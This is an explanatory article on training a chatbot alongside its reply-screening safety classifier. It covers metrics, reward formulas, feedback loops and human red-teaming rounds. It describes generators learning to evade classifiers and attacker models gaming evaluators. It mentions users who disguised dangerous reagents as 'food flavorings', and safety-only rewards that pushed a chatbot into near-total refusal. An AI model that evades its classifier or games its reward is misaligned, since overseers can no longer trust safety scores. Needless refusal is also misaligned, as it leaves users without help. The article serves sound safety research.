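# Training a chatbot together with the classifier that screens its replies

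## How a chatbot's replies are screened and what the two models learn

A chatbot built on a large language model will sometimes write things its developers consider unsafe, such as insults, encouragement to self-harm or working instructions for a weapon. Many developers therefore run a second model alongside it, a classifier that scores each reply and blocks the ones that look unsafe. In co-training, developers update the chatbot and the classifier in turn, each on data that the other helped to produce. They hope that the classifier will learn from the mistakes this particular chatbot makes, and that the chatbot will then make fewer of them. But training against a classifier can also make a chatbot's unsafe replies harder to detect without making them safe, a failure called evasion. Evaluators therefore have to find out whether the replies became safer or only got past the classifier, and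 how many unsafe ones still reach users.

The generator is the dialogue model that writes the replies, and the reply classifier is the model that scores them. Together they form a two-stage system if every reply the classifier flags is blocked or replaced.

### One message through the system

Developers need to check a chatbot's replies because a harmless question can lead to a harmful reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on an openly available reply classifier, explains this with a case like the following. A user asks how toxic a certain pesticide is. The generator starts sensibly, with symptoms and safe handling, but several paragraphs later it gives a route for synthesising the compound.

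The reply classifier takes in the question and the reply and estimates the probability that the reply is unsafe. If the estimate is below a threshold that the developer chose beforehand, the system sends the reply to the user. Otherwise, the system flags the reply and must send something else instead.

Systems differ in what they send in place of a flagged reply. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tried a canned line ("I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", followed by thanks for talking) and a change of subject, with the new topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. The substitute enters the conversation history, so the generator continues from it at the next turn. A system can also discard the flagged reply and have the generator try again. In *Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024),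 the model first criticises and rewrites its own reply, and the user gets a canned refusal only if the rewrite still looks unsafe. HaloGuard leaves the decision to the application, which can cut the reply off, replace the rest of it or send it to a reviewer.

The classifier needs the question because many replies mean nothing without it. "Sure, here is the recipe" is fine after a request for pancakes. Attackers exploit this. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the filters on its Claude models, describes people who got a model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the reply. (The same post uses "two-stage" for something different, a cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges on to a stronger one.)

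Timing also complicates screening. A classifier that waits for the complete reply can judge all of it, but chatbots usually show text as they write it, so the user may already have read the harmful part, such as a synthesis route. Some classifiers therefore score every token (a word or word fragment). *SentGuard* (2026) argues that the first approach is too slow and that the second makes unstable decisions on text whose meaning is incomplete, and proposes scoring each sentence instead. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains its classifier to predict whether a reply will become unsafe. HaloGuard scores every token and permanently flags a reply as soon as one token reaches a probability of 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The higher threshold is meant to catch very short harmful answers, and the lower one is meant to catch replies that gradually become harmful.

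### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can make two kinds of error, and four counts describe its performance on any test. Lenin and colleagues tested HaloGuard on XSTest-Response, a set of 446 replies to prompts that sound risky but are mostly harmless. The counts below are their published rates converted to whole replies.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 73 | 5 | 78 |
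| Safe replies | 20 | 348 | 368 |
| Total | 93 | 353 | 446 |

Recall is the share of unsafe replies that the classifier flags, here 73 of 78, or 94%. Some papers call it the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake, 20 of 368, or 5.4%. Precision looks at the table from the other side and asks how many of the flagged replies were really unsafe: 73 of 93, or 78%. It depends heavily on how common unsafe replies are in the test, and in ordinary traffic they are much rarer than here. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum, which comes to 85%. (Older dialogue papers also use "F1" for a word-overlap score that measures reply quality, an unrelated quantity.)

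These figures probably make the classifier look somewhat better than it is, because its developers built part of its training data around the errors it had made on this test and five others. The figures also apply only to this test. On WildGuardTest, a set of 1,689 replies, the same classifier with the same thresholds had a similar false positive rate, 4.9%, but missed 30% of the unsafe replies.

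Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, as two cases with invented numbers show. In the first, a lower threshold catches three of the five misses in the table but adds thirty false alarms, so recall rises to 97% and precision drops to 60%. In the second, a higher threshold leaves only five false alarms but lets eighteen unsafe replies through, so precision rises to 92% and recall falls to 77%. Compared with the original threshold, F1 only falls from 85% to 84% in the second case, although more than three times as many unsafe replies reach the user. F1 alone is therefore a poor guide to how many unsafe replies get through.

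No threshold suits everyone, partly because people disagree about what is unsafe. To allow for this, the classifier in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third label, "controversial", which a strict mode counts as unsafe and a loose mode counts as safe. When the largest version classified replies, strict mode had the higher F1 on SafeRLHF (70.5 against 64.2) and loose mode had the higher F1 on XSTest (93.7 against 92.1). Lenin and colleagues found that choosing the best threshold separately for each test inflates the average F1 by about three points. A deployed system can't choose thresholds this way because it has no information about which test a message comes from.

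Companies tend to start by deciding how much disruption to ordinary users they will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's post, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats, and then measured how well the system withstood attacks. A system that blocked everything would have perfect recall but be useless. Setting a refusal rate in advance is meant to limit over-refusal, which is refusing, deflecting or blocking when a normal answer would have been safe.

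### How each model learns

The reply classifier learns by supervised learning. Its trainers collect replies, label each one and have the model predict the label. A loss function gives a high value when the model assigned the correct label a low probability, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss across the whole collection.

Most of the difficulty is in collecting the labelled data. For Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team assembled more than 1.19 million labelled samples, about 59% of them replies and the rest prompts. Chatbots that have had safety training rarely write anything unsafe, so the team got its unsafe replies from a base model without that training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and the results agreed with a human-labelled sample at an F1 above 0.9. That agreement is good, but the classifier still learns from other models' labels,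 including the wrong ones. Public tests contain wrong labels too. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version of HaloGuard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some cases counted under both causes.

A classifier may also learn something its trainers did not intend. In HaloGuard's first training set, nearly 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the model learned to judge the prompt and ignore the reply. Given matched pairs, in which the same prompt has one safe and one unsafe reply, it sorted only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In an early attempt at a fix, the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the model began to pass whole topics. It had developed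 blind spots, which are kinds of unsafe reply that a classifier lets through as safe. A second training set, in which every safe reply had an unsafe twin to the same prompt, finally fixed the problem. This matters for co-training because the generator supplies many of the classifier's examples and so strongly affects which shortcuts are available.

Xu and colleagues give two reasons to train the generator even when a classifier screens its replies. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifier off, and running two models costs more than running one. There are three common ways to train the generator.

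Supervised fine-tuning trains the generator on prompts paired with good replies, which makes it more likely to write those replies. Xu and colleagues did this with a frozen classifier, one that doesn't change while the generator learns from it. They ran the classifier over old training conversations, and wherever it flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained the generator on the altered conversations in the normal way and called the result "baked-in" safety.

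Preference learning trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known version.

In reinforcement learning, the generator learns from scores rather than example answers. It writes a reply, a scoring model gives the reply a number, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This method puts the most pressure on the scorer, because the generator may find any sort of text that scores well, including text nobody intended. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a copy of the generator from before this training. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) explains that the generator maximises its average score minus a constant times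 the KL distance between the two models, and that without the penalty it can decline into repeating a single high-scoring reply. The penalty limits how far the generator moves, but it doesn't distinguish a move towards safer replies from a move towards unsafe replies that the classifier misses.

A chatbot rewarded only for safety can learn to refuse instead of helping, as happened in the Qwen Team's own trial. The team trained a small chatbot by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when a frozen Qwen3Guard classified both the reply and the reasoning before it as safe, and 0 otherwise. In the mode without written reasoning, refusals rose from 12.9% of replies to 96.6%. With a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the figure was 5.3%.

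### One round of co-training

A frozen scorer also becomes less reliable as the generator trains, which is the main argument for updating both models. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* describes this as a shift in distribution. After some training, the generator's replies no longer resemble the ones that people labelled for the scorer, so the scores become less reliable while the generator still depends on them. The traditional solution is to pay people to label new replies. Co-training instead updates the scorer as part of the training loop. One full cycle, called a round, works as follows.

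1. Sample. The current generator answers a set of prompts, usually ones meant to provoke it. Zhou and colleagues started from 200 provocative statements and ran conversations of three turns on each, three times over with different random seeds.
2. Label. Some label source decides which replies are really unsafe. Zhou and colleagues used ShieldLM, a separate judge model that gives a verdict and a written explanation and that never changes during the training.
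3. Update the classifier on the newly labelled replies, commonly mixed with older ones.
4. Update the generator, with the classifier held fixed, towards replies that score as safe.
5. Test both models on prompts kept out of the training. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts to provoke an unsafe reply that succeed.

The next round starts with the updated models, so it should turn up harder cases. A round need not require much computing. Zhou and colleagues report about three hours of sampling and judging and an hour and a half of training, on four graphics processors.

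Test results can mislead if the classifier that trained the chatbot also grades it, because a chatbot that has learned to evade that classifier will score very well. The grade should come from people or from a held-out classifier, which takes no part in training the chatbot. The Qwen Team graded its chatbot with WildGuard (another lab's classifier) and a large general-purpose model instead of Qwen3Guard, which it had used in training.

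Few studies carry out all five steps as written, and the differences affect what their results can show. The most obvious difference is which model changes. "Baked-in" safety training changed only the generator. Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers provoke chatbots into unsafe replies and used the conversations to train a better classifier, without changing the generator. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* updates both models in turn, training each for one pass over the data while the other stays fixed.

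Who supplies the labels matters at least as much. Xu and colleagues had each crowdworker mark the bot's replies during the conversation and had three others check the marks. Labeling with ShieldLM costs less, but the models will learn its mistakes. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* avoids judging new replies because its scorer learns to rank a prepared "golden" answer above whatever the generator wrote. This saves a lot of annotation, but even a safe reply from the generator counts as the worse one.

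In Zhou and colleagues' system, a single model answers users under one instruction and checks replies under another. Steps 3 and 4 become one step, and the training data consist of the judge's verdicts and explanations, with no model answers, so any improvement in the replies has to come from training on checking. Sharing weights saves memory but makes it harder to tell which skill improved, and a gap in the model's knowledge may affect both the reply and the check.

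Finally, trainers can keep or drop data from earlier rounds. Zhou and colleagues kept it, training each round on both current and earlier conversations. A classifier trained only on the latest replies could get better at judging those but forget how to judge earlier kinds, which the generator might then start producing again.

Training a chatbot together with its classifier derives from the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator imitates real data and a discriminator learns to tell the imitations from the originals. Each improves by training against the other. *End-to-end Adversarial Learning for Generative Conversational Agents* (2017) was an early application of this method to chatbots. Its discriminator labelled text only as human or machine-made, so a fluent insult could pass.

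### Methods with similar names

In machine learning, "co-training" usually refers to a different method, in which two classifiers label training data for each other. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) uses it to classify web pages when there are few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A page can be described by the words on it or by the words in links that point to it. One classifier learns from each description, and each then labels the pages it is most confident about, which gives the pair more training data. The two classifiers cooperate, and neither generates text or is rewarded for deceiving the other.

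Prompt filters are more closely related to reply screening. The survey *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) places input and output filters together in the outermost layer of a chatbot's defences, and many products use both. Filtering prompts is easier because the whole text is available before the filter decides, and a generator can't learn to evade the filter by changing its replies. But a prompt filter would have passed the pesticide question, and it will block some alarming prompts that the generator would have answered well. When HaloGuard 2.0 had learned only from its first training set, it classified replies largely by their prompts, so it was in effect a prompt filter wrongly placed on the output.

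Attacker models write prompts but do not screen replies. OpenAI's GPT-Red, the subject of *GPT-Red* (2026), learned by self-play to find attacks, and the company used it to harden GPT-5.6, chiefly against prompt injections (hostile instructions planted in text that a model processes). In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model writes the attack and then answers it. An attacker can supply the prompts for a round of co-training, and Zhou and colleagues trained one for that purpose, but a chatbot trained against an attacker still needs something else to decide whether its answers were safe.

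*CHILLGuard* (2026) describes three iterations of "generator-classifier collaborative training", in which the generator writes training material for a Chinese-language safety classifier. The classifier is the finished product, so despite the name, this is not co-training of a chatbot and the classifier that screens its replies.

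## What alternating training does in theory

In each round of co-training, the classifier and the generator have different training objectives. Most theoretical predictions about co-training follow from how these objectives interact.

### The two objectives

Let x stand for the conversation so far and y for a reply. The generator, written π, gives every possible reply a probability. The classifier gives each reply a score c(x, y), from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. The label source supplies a label s, equal to 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. The classifier's training adjusts its weights to

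minimise E[ −s log c(x, y) − (1 − s) log(1 − c(x, y)) ]

where E means the average over conversations and over replies sampled from the current generator. The quantity in brackets is the loss on a single reply. Because the average runs over current replies, any change in the generator also changes the classifier's task.

The generator then trains, with the classifier fixed, to

maximise E[ q(x, y) − λ c(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

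Here q is a score for the quality of the reply, and λ sets how heavily the classifier's score counts against it. The last term is the KL penalty, where π₀ is the reference model and β sets the penalty's strength.

The generator's problem has an exact solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best generator is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted:

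π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( [q(x, y) − λ c(x, y)] / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose λ is five times β, and take two replies of equal quality, one with a score of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. After training, the first is about 55 times less likely relative to the second than it was in the reference model. The true label s appears nowhere in the formula, so an unsafe reply with a score of 0.1 benefits exactly as much as a safe one. Real training only approximates this solution. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, the usual algorithms optimise substitutes for the objective.

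Korbak and colleagues also consider an outright ban, under which forbidden replies get probability zero and all others keep their relative probabilities. Leaving the generator unchanged, discarding any forbidden reply and sampling again produces the same distribution. So even if training against a frozen classifier that only passes or blocks replies works perfectly, the generator's replies are no safer than those of the untrained generator behind the same classifier with resampling. The training removes the need to resample, but it does nothing about the unsafe replies that the classifier misses.

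### Where the labels come from

These objectives resemble those of a GAN, but a GAN's labels cost nothing. In the original version, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, the discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample is real, and both models train on a single quantity:

min over G, max over D: E[ log D(real sample) ] + E[ log(1 − D(generated sample)) ]

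The training program draws each sample from either the data or the generator, so it can label an unlimited number of them. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited model capacity, the game has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every sample. That discriminator is useless, which doesn't matter if only the generator is wanted, but a reply classifier has to keep working after training ends.

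Recent work on language models still uses labels that come automatically from knowing the source of each text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to imitate GPT-5-Chat while a discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart. In *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the discriminator separates human from machine text. But the source of a text doesn't determine whether it is unsafe, since people write threats and chatbots write harmless recipes, so someone or something outside the training loop has to supply the safety labels. Retraining the classifier on its own verdicts would only reinforce the judgments it already makes.

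Safety co-training also differs from GAN training, where one model is trained to raise a number and the other to lower it. A reply classifier and a generator could both do perfectly if the generator wrote only safe, useful replies and the classifier passed them all. Their objectives conflict over unsafe replies, where the generator benefits from any drop in the classifier's score, whatever caused it.

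The closest formal statement of the whole loop is the min-max problem in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, in which r is a reward model that gives better replies higher scores:

min over r, max over π: E[ r(x, generated reply) ] − E[ r(x, golden reply) ]

subject to KL(P ‖ Q) < η₂ and KL(π ‖ π₀) < η₁

The generator raises the scores of its own replies, while the reward model widens the gap between those scores and the scores of the prepared "golden" answers. The familiar KL limit constrains the generator, π. A second limit keeps the reward model close to human judgments already collected. It does this by keeping Q, the probability the reward model implies that one reply is preferred to another, close to P, the probability that people prefer it.

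This second limit is essential. On test pairs labelled by people, where guessing would get 50% right, the starting reward model got 63.0%. One round of the game raised this to 66.7% with the limit but lowered it to 56.6% without it. Three rounds with the limit raised accuracy to 67.6%. The calibration error, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, rose from 0.019 to 0.031. That increase would be a real drawback for a classifier that blocks at a fixed probability. The golden answers also came from GPT-4 instead of people, and r measures general preference rather than safety, so the formulation has no term for the unsafe replies that get past a filter.

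### What reaches the user

Users of a two-stage system are affected by the unsafe replies that it delivers. Let u be the share of the generator's replies that are unsafe and R the classifier's recall on those same replies. Out of N replies, uN are unsafe and the classifier flags RuN of them. If the system replaces every flagged reply with something safe, then

share of unsafe replies delivered = u × (1 − R)

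Training changes both factors. A recall figure from an old test set doesn't belong in this formula, because it was measured on replies that the generator may no longer write.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 unsafe replies, 800 of a kind the classifier always catches and 200 of a kind it never catches. The developer then freezes the classifier, trains the generator against it, and repeats the test with the same prompts.

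| | Unsafe replies written | Flagged | Delivered | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| All 800 become safe | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| 500 become safe, 300 change into the undetected kind | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

In the second row, recall falls to zero without any evasion, because the generator has stopped producing the unsafe replies the classifier could detect and still produces the ones it misses. In the third row, recall is zero because the generator evades the classifier, and two and a half times as many unsafe replies reach the user as before. Recall therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases. Testing on a saved set of the original 1,000 replies doesn't either, because the frozen classifier would still score 80% on it. The developer has to get new replies labelled and count the unsafe ones.

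The third row is an improvement only for a product that runs without the filter, where the number of unsafe replies delivered falls from 1,000 to 500. With the filter on, it rises from 200 to 500.

The generator can produce the third row without discovering any trick. Suppose one very provocative prompt drew all 1,000 unsafe replies, along with 333 safe ones. Banning the 800 unsafe replies that the classifier detects leaves 533 replies, 200 of them unsafe. According to Korbak and colleagues' result, the trained generator keeps these proportions, so a new sample of 1,333 replies would contain about 500 undetected unsafe ones. If the prompt had instead drawn 9,000 safe replies along with the 1,000 unsafe ones, a new sample of 10,000 would contain only about 217. The danger is therefore greatest on prompts that rarely get a safe answer. Discarding the detected replies and resampling would have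 the same effect, whereas replacing them with a canned refusal would have kept the number of undetected unsafe replies at 200.

Relabelling in the next round can repair much of this. The label source marks the 500 new replies as unsafe, and the classifier learns to catch them. The generator then trains against a classifier without that blind spot. But suppose the label source recognises only 450 of the 500 and labels the other 50 safe. The classifier learns to pass those 50, and its recall appears to be 100% if the same label source grades it. Relabelling can repair a blind spot only if the sample includes replies that exploit it and the label source recognises them as unsafe.

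### Hard cases sharpen the classifier

Co-training creates several feedback loops at once. In the helpful one, each round gives the classifier the cases it gets wrong. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a simplified version in which people find all the current classifier's mistakes on a fixed population of examples. The next classifier then trains on a mixture of the original data and all the mistakes found so far.

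If each classifier learned its training mixture perfectly, it would never repeat a predecessor's mistake. No two of three successive classifiers would then share a mistake, so a majority vote among them would always be right. If the classifiers instead learn with an error rate of ε, the vote of three has an error of order ε², as long as the original data resemble the population. An error rate of 10% would fall to roughly 1%. Further improvement is not guaranteed beyond three rounds, because later classifiers can lose what earlier ones had learned. A more complicated scheme that runs several such sequences and combines them reduces the error to order ε³.

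Wrong labels make alternating training work less well. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of replies and the label source is wrong on a different 2%. They then disagree on 3% of replies, and the classifier is right in two thirds of those cases. Training it on its apparent mistakes would mostly teach it errors. Shirali and colleagues prove that noisy labels cause the collected data to concentrate on mislabelled examples. The usual remedy is to get a second opinion on apparent mistakes before training on them, and to keep plenty of ordinary examples in the training data.

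Their population stays the same while the classifier improves. In co-training the generator reacts, so even the ε² result doesn't carry over directly.

### Unsafe examples become scarce

As alternating training makes the chatbot safer, it produces fewer unsafe replies for the classifier to learn from, and people must label more replies to find them. Finding 500 takes about 5,000 labels when 10% of replies are unsafe, and about 500,000 when 0.1% are. At a minute per label, 500,000 labels would take one person around four years of full-time work.

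Finding the classifier's blind spots requires labeling replies that it passed. Replies with high classifier scores are more often unsafe, but labeling only those would miss all 200 undetected replies in the example above.

Developers can give the classifier more unsafe replies to learn from by using provocative prompts, keeping unsafe replies from earlier rounds, or sampling from a model without safety training, as the Qwen Team did for Qwen3Guard. None of these methods reproduces the replies the current generator gives in ordinary use, so developers still need a separate sample of those replies to estimate how many unsafe ones the classifier misses.

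### The generator copies the classifier's errors

The reweighting formula implies that training makes the generator produce more of the unsafe replies that the classifier wrongly scores low, and fewer of the safe replies that it wrongly scores high. The effect strengthens as λ grows relative to β.

Chi and colleagues compared a frozen discriminator with one that they kept updating. With the frozen one, the small model began to exploit errors in the scores after about 300 training steps, writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. With the updated one, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. This is good evidence that updating the discriminator helps, but in this setting the labels were always correct and took no effort to obtain.

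Safety labels can be wrong, and a model can also exploit whatever produces them. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes an attacker model trained on a safety evaluator's verdicts. Its reward kept rising while its prompts drifted away from the harmful requests they were supposed to carry. For a request seeking a social security number, the model wrote an "attack" that contained only rules for formatting the answer.

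Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) give the most detailed measurements of repeated rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They ran four rounds with a small generator of 410 million parameters. In each round they trained a reward model on the current generator's replies, with a much larger "gold" model standing in for human labellers. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator had moved far enough from its starting point. Retraining narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores, and after four rounds the gold score stayed positive even at large distances. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and the generator still exploited the reward model to some extent after the fourth.

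The standard remedies are fresh labels on current replies, a KL penalty and early stopping, with a held-out classifier or human graders to detect when scores and real safety begin to diverge. Wolf and colleagues treated the gold model's labels as correct by construction. Real labels contain errors, which the generator can learn through the classifier, so a developer would probably get worse results than theirs.

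### Both models drift towards over-refusal

A refusal nearly always gets a low unsafe score, so a heavy penalty on that score favours refusing. Suppose a helpful answer to a medical question has a quality of 1 and, because of its subject, an unsafe score of 0.3, while a refusal has a quality of 0.2 and an unsafe score of 0. If the penalty weight λ is 2, the helpful answer's reward is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is higher than the refusal's 0.2. If λ is 3, the helpful answer's reward falls to 0.1, and the generator learns to refuse.

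The classifier can then make the problem worse. Once the generator has stopped giving safe answers to medical questions, the next round's data contain few examples of them. Apart from refusals, most of the remaining medical replies may be unsafe, so the classifier can learn to treat the subject itself as a warning sign. It then gives medical replies higher scores, and the generator avoids the topic even more.

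One remedy is to reward helpfulness as well as safety, as the Qwen Team did. How the two rewards are combined also matters. Damani and colleagues multiply their two signals instead of adding them, so in their bug-fixing task a program gets no reward unless it passes its tests, however human it looks. A chatbot's reward could similarly be its quality score times one minus its unsafe score. In the medical example, this gives the helpful answer 0.7 and the refusal 0.2, with no λ to set. The quality score would have to be high for refusals of dangerous requests, or the generator would get almost no reward for correctly refusing.

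The remedy for the classifier is to keep adding safe replies on sensitive subjects to its training data, preferably paired with unsafe replies to the same prompts, as HaloGuard's developers did. The developer also needs to check the false positive rate on ordinary conversations after every round, because the loop will produce fewer and fewer of the replies that reveal the problem.

### The models cycle and forget

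If a round succeeds completely, the generator writes only safe replies, and a classifier trained on those replies alone can reach zero error by passing everything. The unsafe-score penalty then disappears, and the KL penalty pulls the generator back towards the reference model, which still writes unsafe replies. The classifier has to relearn to flag them, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

*An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested several remedies together. Its discriminator learned to distinguish human from machine replies in Reddit conversations, so nobody had to label the replies by hand. In each round, a generator trained by reinforcement learning to fool the discriminator, then the discriminator trained on the results. The method differed from an ordinary GAN in two main ways.

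Gao and colleagues trained the discriminator on the replies of every past attacker, not only the latest. They also reset the generator to its original weights before each attack, because early attackers learned to beat the discriminator with gibberish (one answered "Why does anything exist?" in mangled biblical English), and further training rarely made such a generator fluent again.

They also used accuracy thresholds to decide when to switch. An attack ended when the discriminator's accuracy fell below a lower threshold, and a defence ended when its accuracy on every past attacker's replies rose above a higher one. Each phase also had a step limit. Such thresholds keep either model from getting too far ahead. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator may collapse into producing the same few outputs. The starting balance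 also matters. When Chi and colleagues left out the discriminator's preliminary training, their method did slightly worse than plain imitation of the teacher.

After about 30 turns, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above 75% against all past attackers, and it scored 85% against the worst of them. A GAN-style version, without resets or data from old attackers, scored 41% in the same comparison because learning to stop the latest attack had made it worse at stopping earlier ones.

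Variety among the attacks mattered just as much. With the human-or-machine discriminator alone, the generator found one pattern that worked in almost any conversation, so the discriminator was trained on little else. Gao and colleagues therefore also scored each reply on whether it fitted its conversation, and they varied the randomness of sampling. Without these measures, worst-case accuracy was only 35%. Even the full method reached only 63% accuracy against replies that GPT-3 sampled at random, which were not in the discriminator's training data.

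Gao and colleagues wanted a good discriminator and could throw away every generator, but the same advice seems to apply to a chatbot developer who wants to keep the generator. Wolf and colleagues got their best and most reliable results by pooling the data from all rounds and restarting the generator from its original weights each time. Generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model. Restarting the reward model also helped. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, a reward model that continued from its previous weights had about three times the calibration error by the third round and no longer improved the generator.

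Resets take computing time, and the generator has to relearn its safe behaviour every round. The old replies and the improved classifier preserve the progress from earlier rounds.

### Why a stable end point need not be a good one

Even if the cycling stops, the result may be poor. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a way to analyse this. They study predictive models that change the data they make predictions about. A bank's credit model, for example, leads applicants to alter their finances. In co-training, a classifier with weights θ leads to a generator trained against it, and that generator produces a new distribution of replies, D(θ). The classifier's performative risk is its average loss on the replies that it brings about itself:

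PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A classifier is performatively optimal if no other classifier has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) returns the same θ. Neither property implies the other. A stable classifier is the best one for the replies it now screens, but a different classifier might have led to much better replies.

Perdomo and colleagues give a small example in which retraining never settles. The model is a single prediction between 0 and 1. If the prediction is ½ or more, the outcome is 0, and otherwise the outcome is 1. Each retraining sets the prediction to the previous outcome, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 and are as wrong as possible every time. A constant prediction of ½ would cut the squared error from 1 to ¼.

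They also prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and the data depend only weakly on the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. A large neural network doesn't have a bowl-shaped loss, and a generator trained by reinforcement learning may change a lot when the scores change slightly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that real co-training converges. The safety theorem in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one.

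Retraining can even converge to the worst possible result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a family of examples. In one, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, deploying it moves the data to z = 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. For any fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, and θ shrinks towards 0. But the model's loss after the data have moved is ½θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0.

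Co-training could plausibly get stuck in states that are bad for users. The generator might write unsafe replies that the label source mistakes for safe ones. The classifier then passes them, and because measured error is zero, another round changes nothing. Alternatively, the generator might refuse every question on a subject while the classifier blocks every real answer to it. Neither model gains by changing alone, although users would be better off if both changed.

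Perdomo and colleagues' framework assumes that the data depend only on the current model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the environment reacting to each model as if it were the first one deployed. A generator that continues training from the previous round breaks this assumption, because its replies also depend on earlier classifiers. If the generator is reset every round, the assumption nearly holds.

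The alternative to repeated retraining is to anticipate the reaction to a classifier before choosing it. A bank can only guess how applicants will respond, but a chatbot developer owns the generator and can observe its response directly, by training a copy against each candidate classifier and counting the unsafe replies that still get through. This requires a full training run for every candidate. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a stable model is easy to recognise because one retraining is enough to check it. Proving that a model is optimal would mean comparing it with every possible alternative, and a developer can realistically try only a few.

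## Rounds in which people attack the chatbot or its classifier

Before researchers automated these loops, they paid people to supply both the hard cases and the labels. In three of the four main studies, the generator never changed, so it could not learn to evade the classifier. Their results show only how much a classifier improves when people keep attacking it. In the fourth, Meta opened a chatbot to the public and then trained both the classifier and the chatbot on the conversations.

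### Attacking the classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, set out the basic procedure. They started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them abusive. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would pass. Each worker had five chances to score a point, with two attempts at each, and saw the classifier's verdict after every attempt, so they could learn its weaknesses. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they mixed them with nine times as many harmless ones, retrained the classifier on everything collected so far and had workers attack the new version. People wrote all the messages, with no chatbot involved, and the classifier judged each message in isolation.

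The table gives the attackers' average score against each version, along with that version's results on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

| Classifier | Attackers' score (out of 5) | Precision on Wikipedia | Recall on Wikipedia | F1 on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 85.3% | 81.5% | 83.4% |
| After round 1 | 2.56 | 78.6% | 84.3% | 81.3% |
| After round 2 | 1.60 | 73.3% | 85.4% | 78.9% |
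| After round 3 | 2.89 (with conversation context) | 71.4% | 86.1% | 78.0% |

The attackers had to change their methods as the classifier improved. When Dinan and colleagues asked for offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18% contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% in the attack rounds. In the attack rounds, people relied more on negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and remarks that only a reader with some background knowledge would find offensive.

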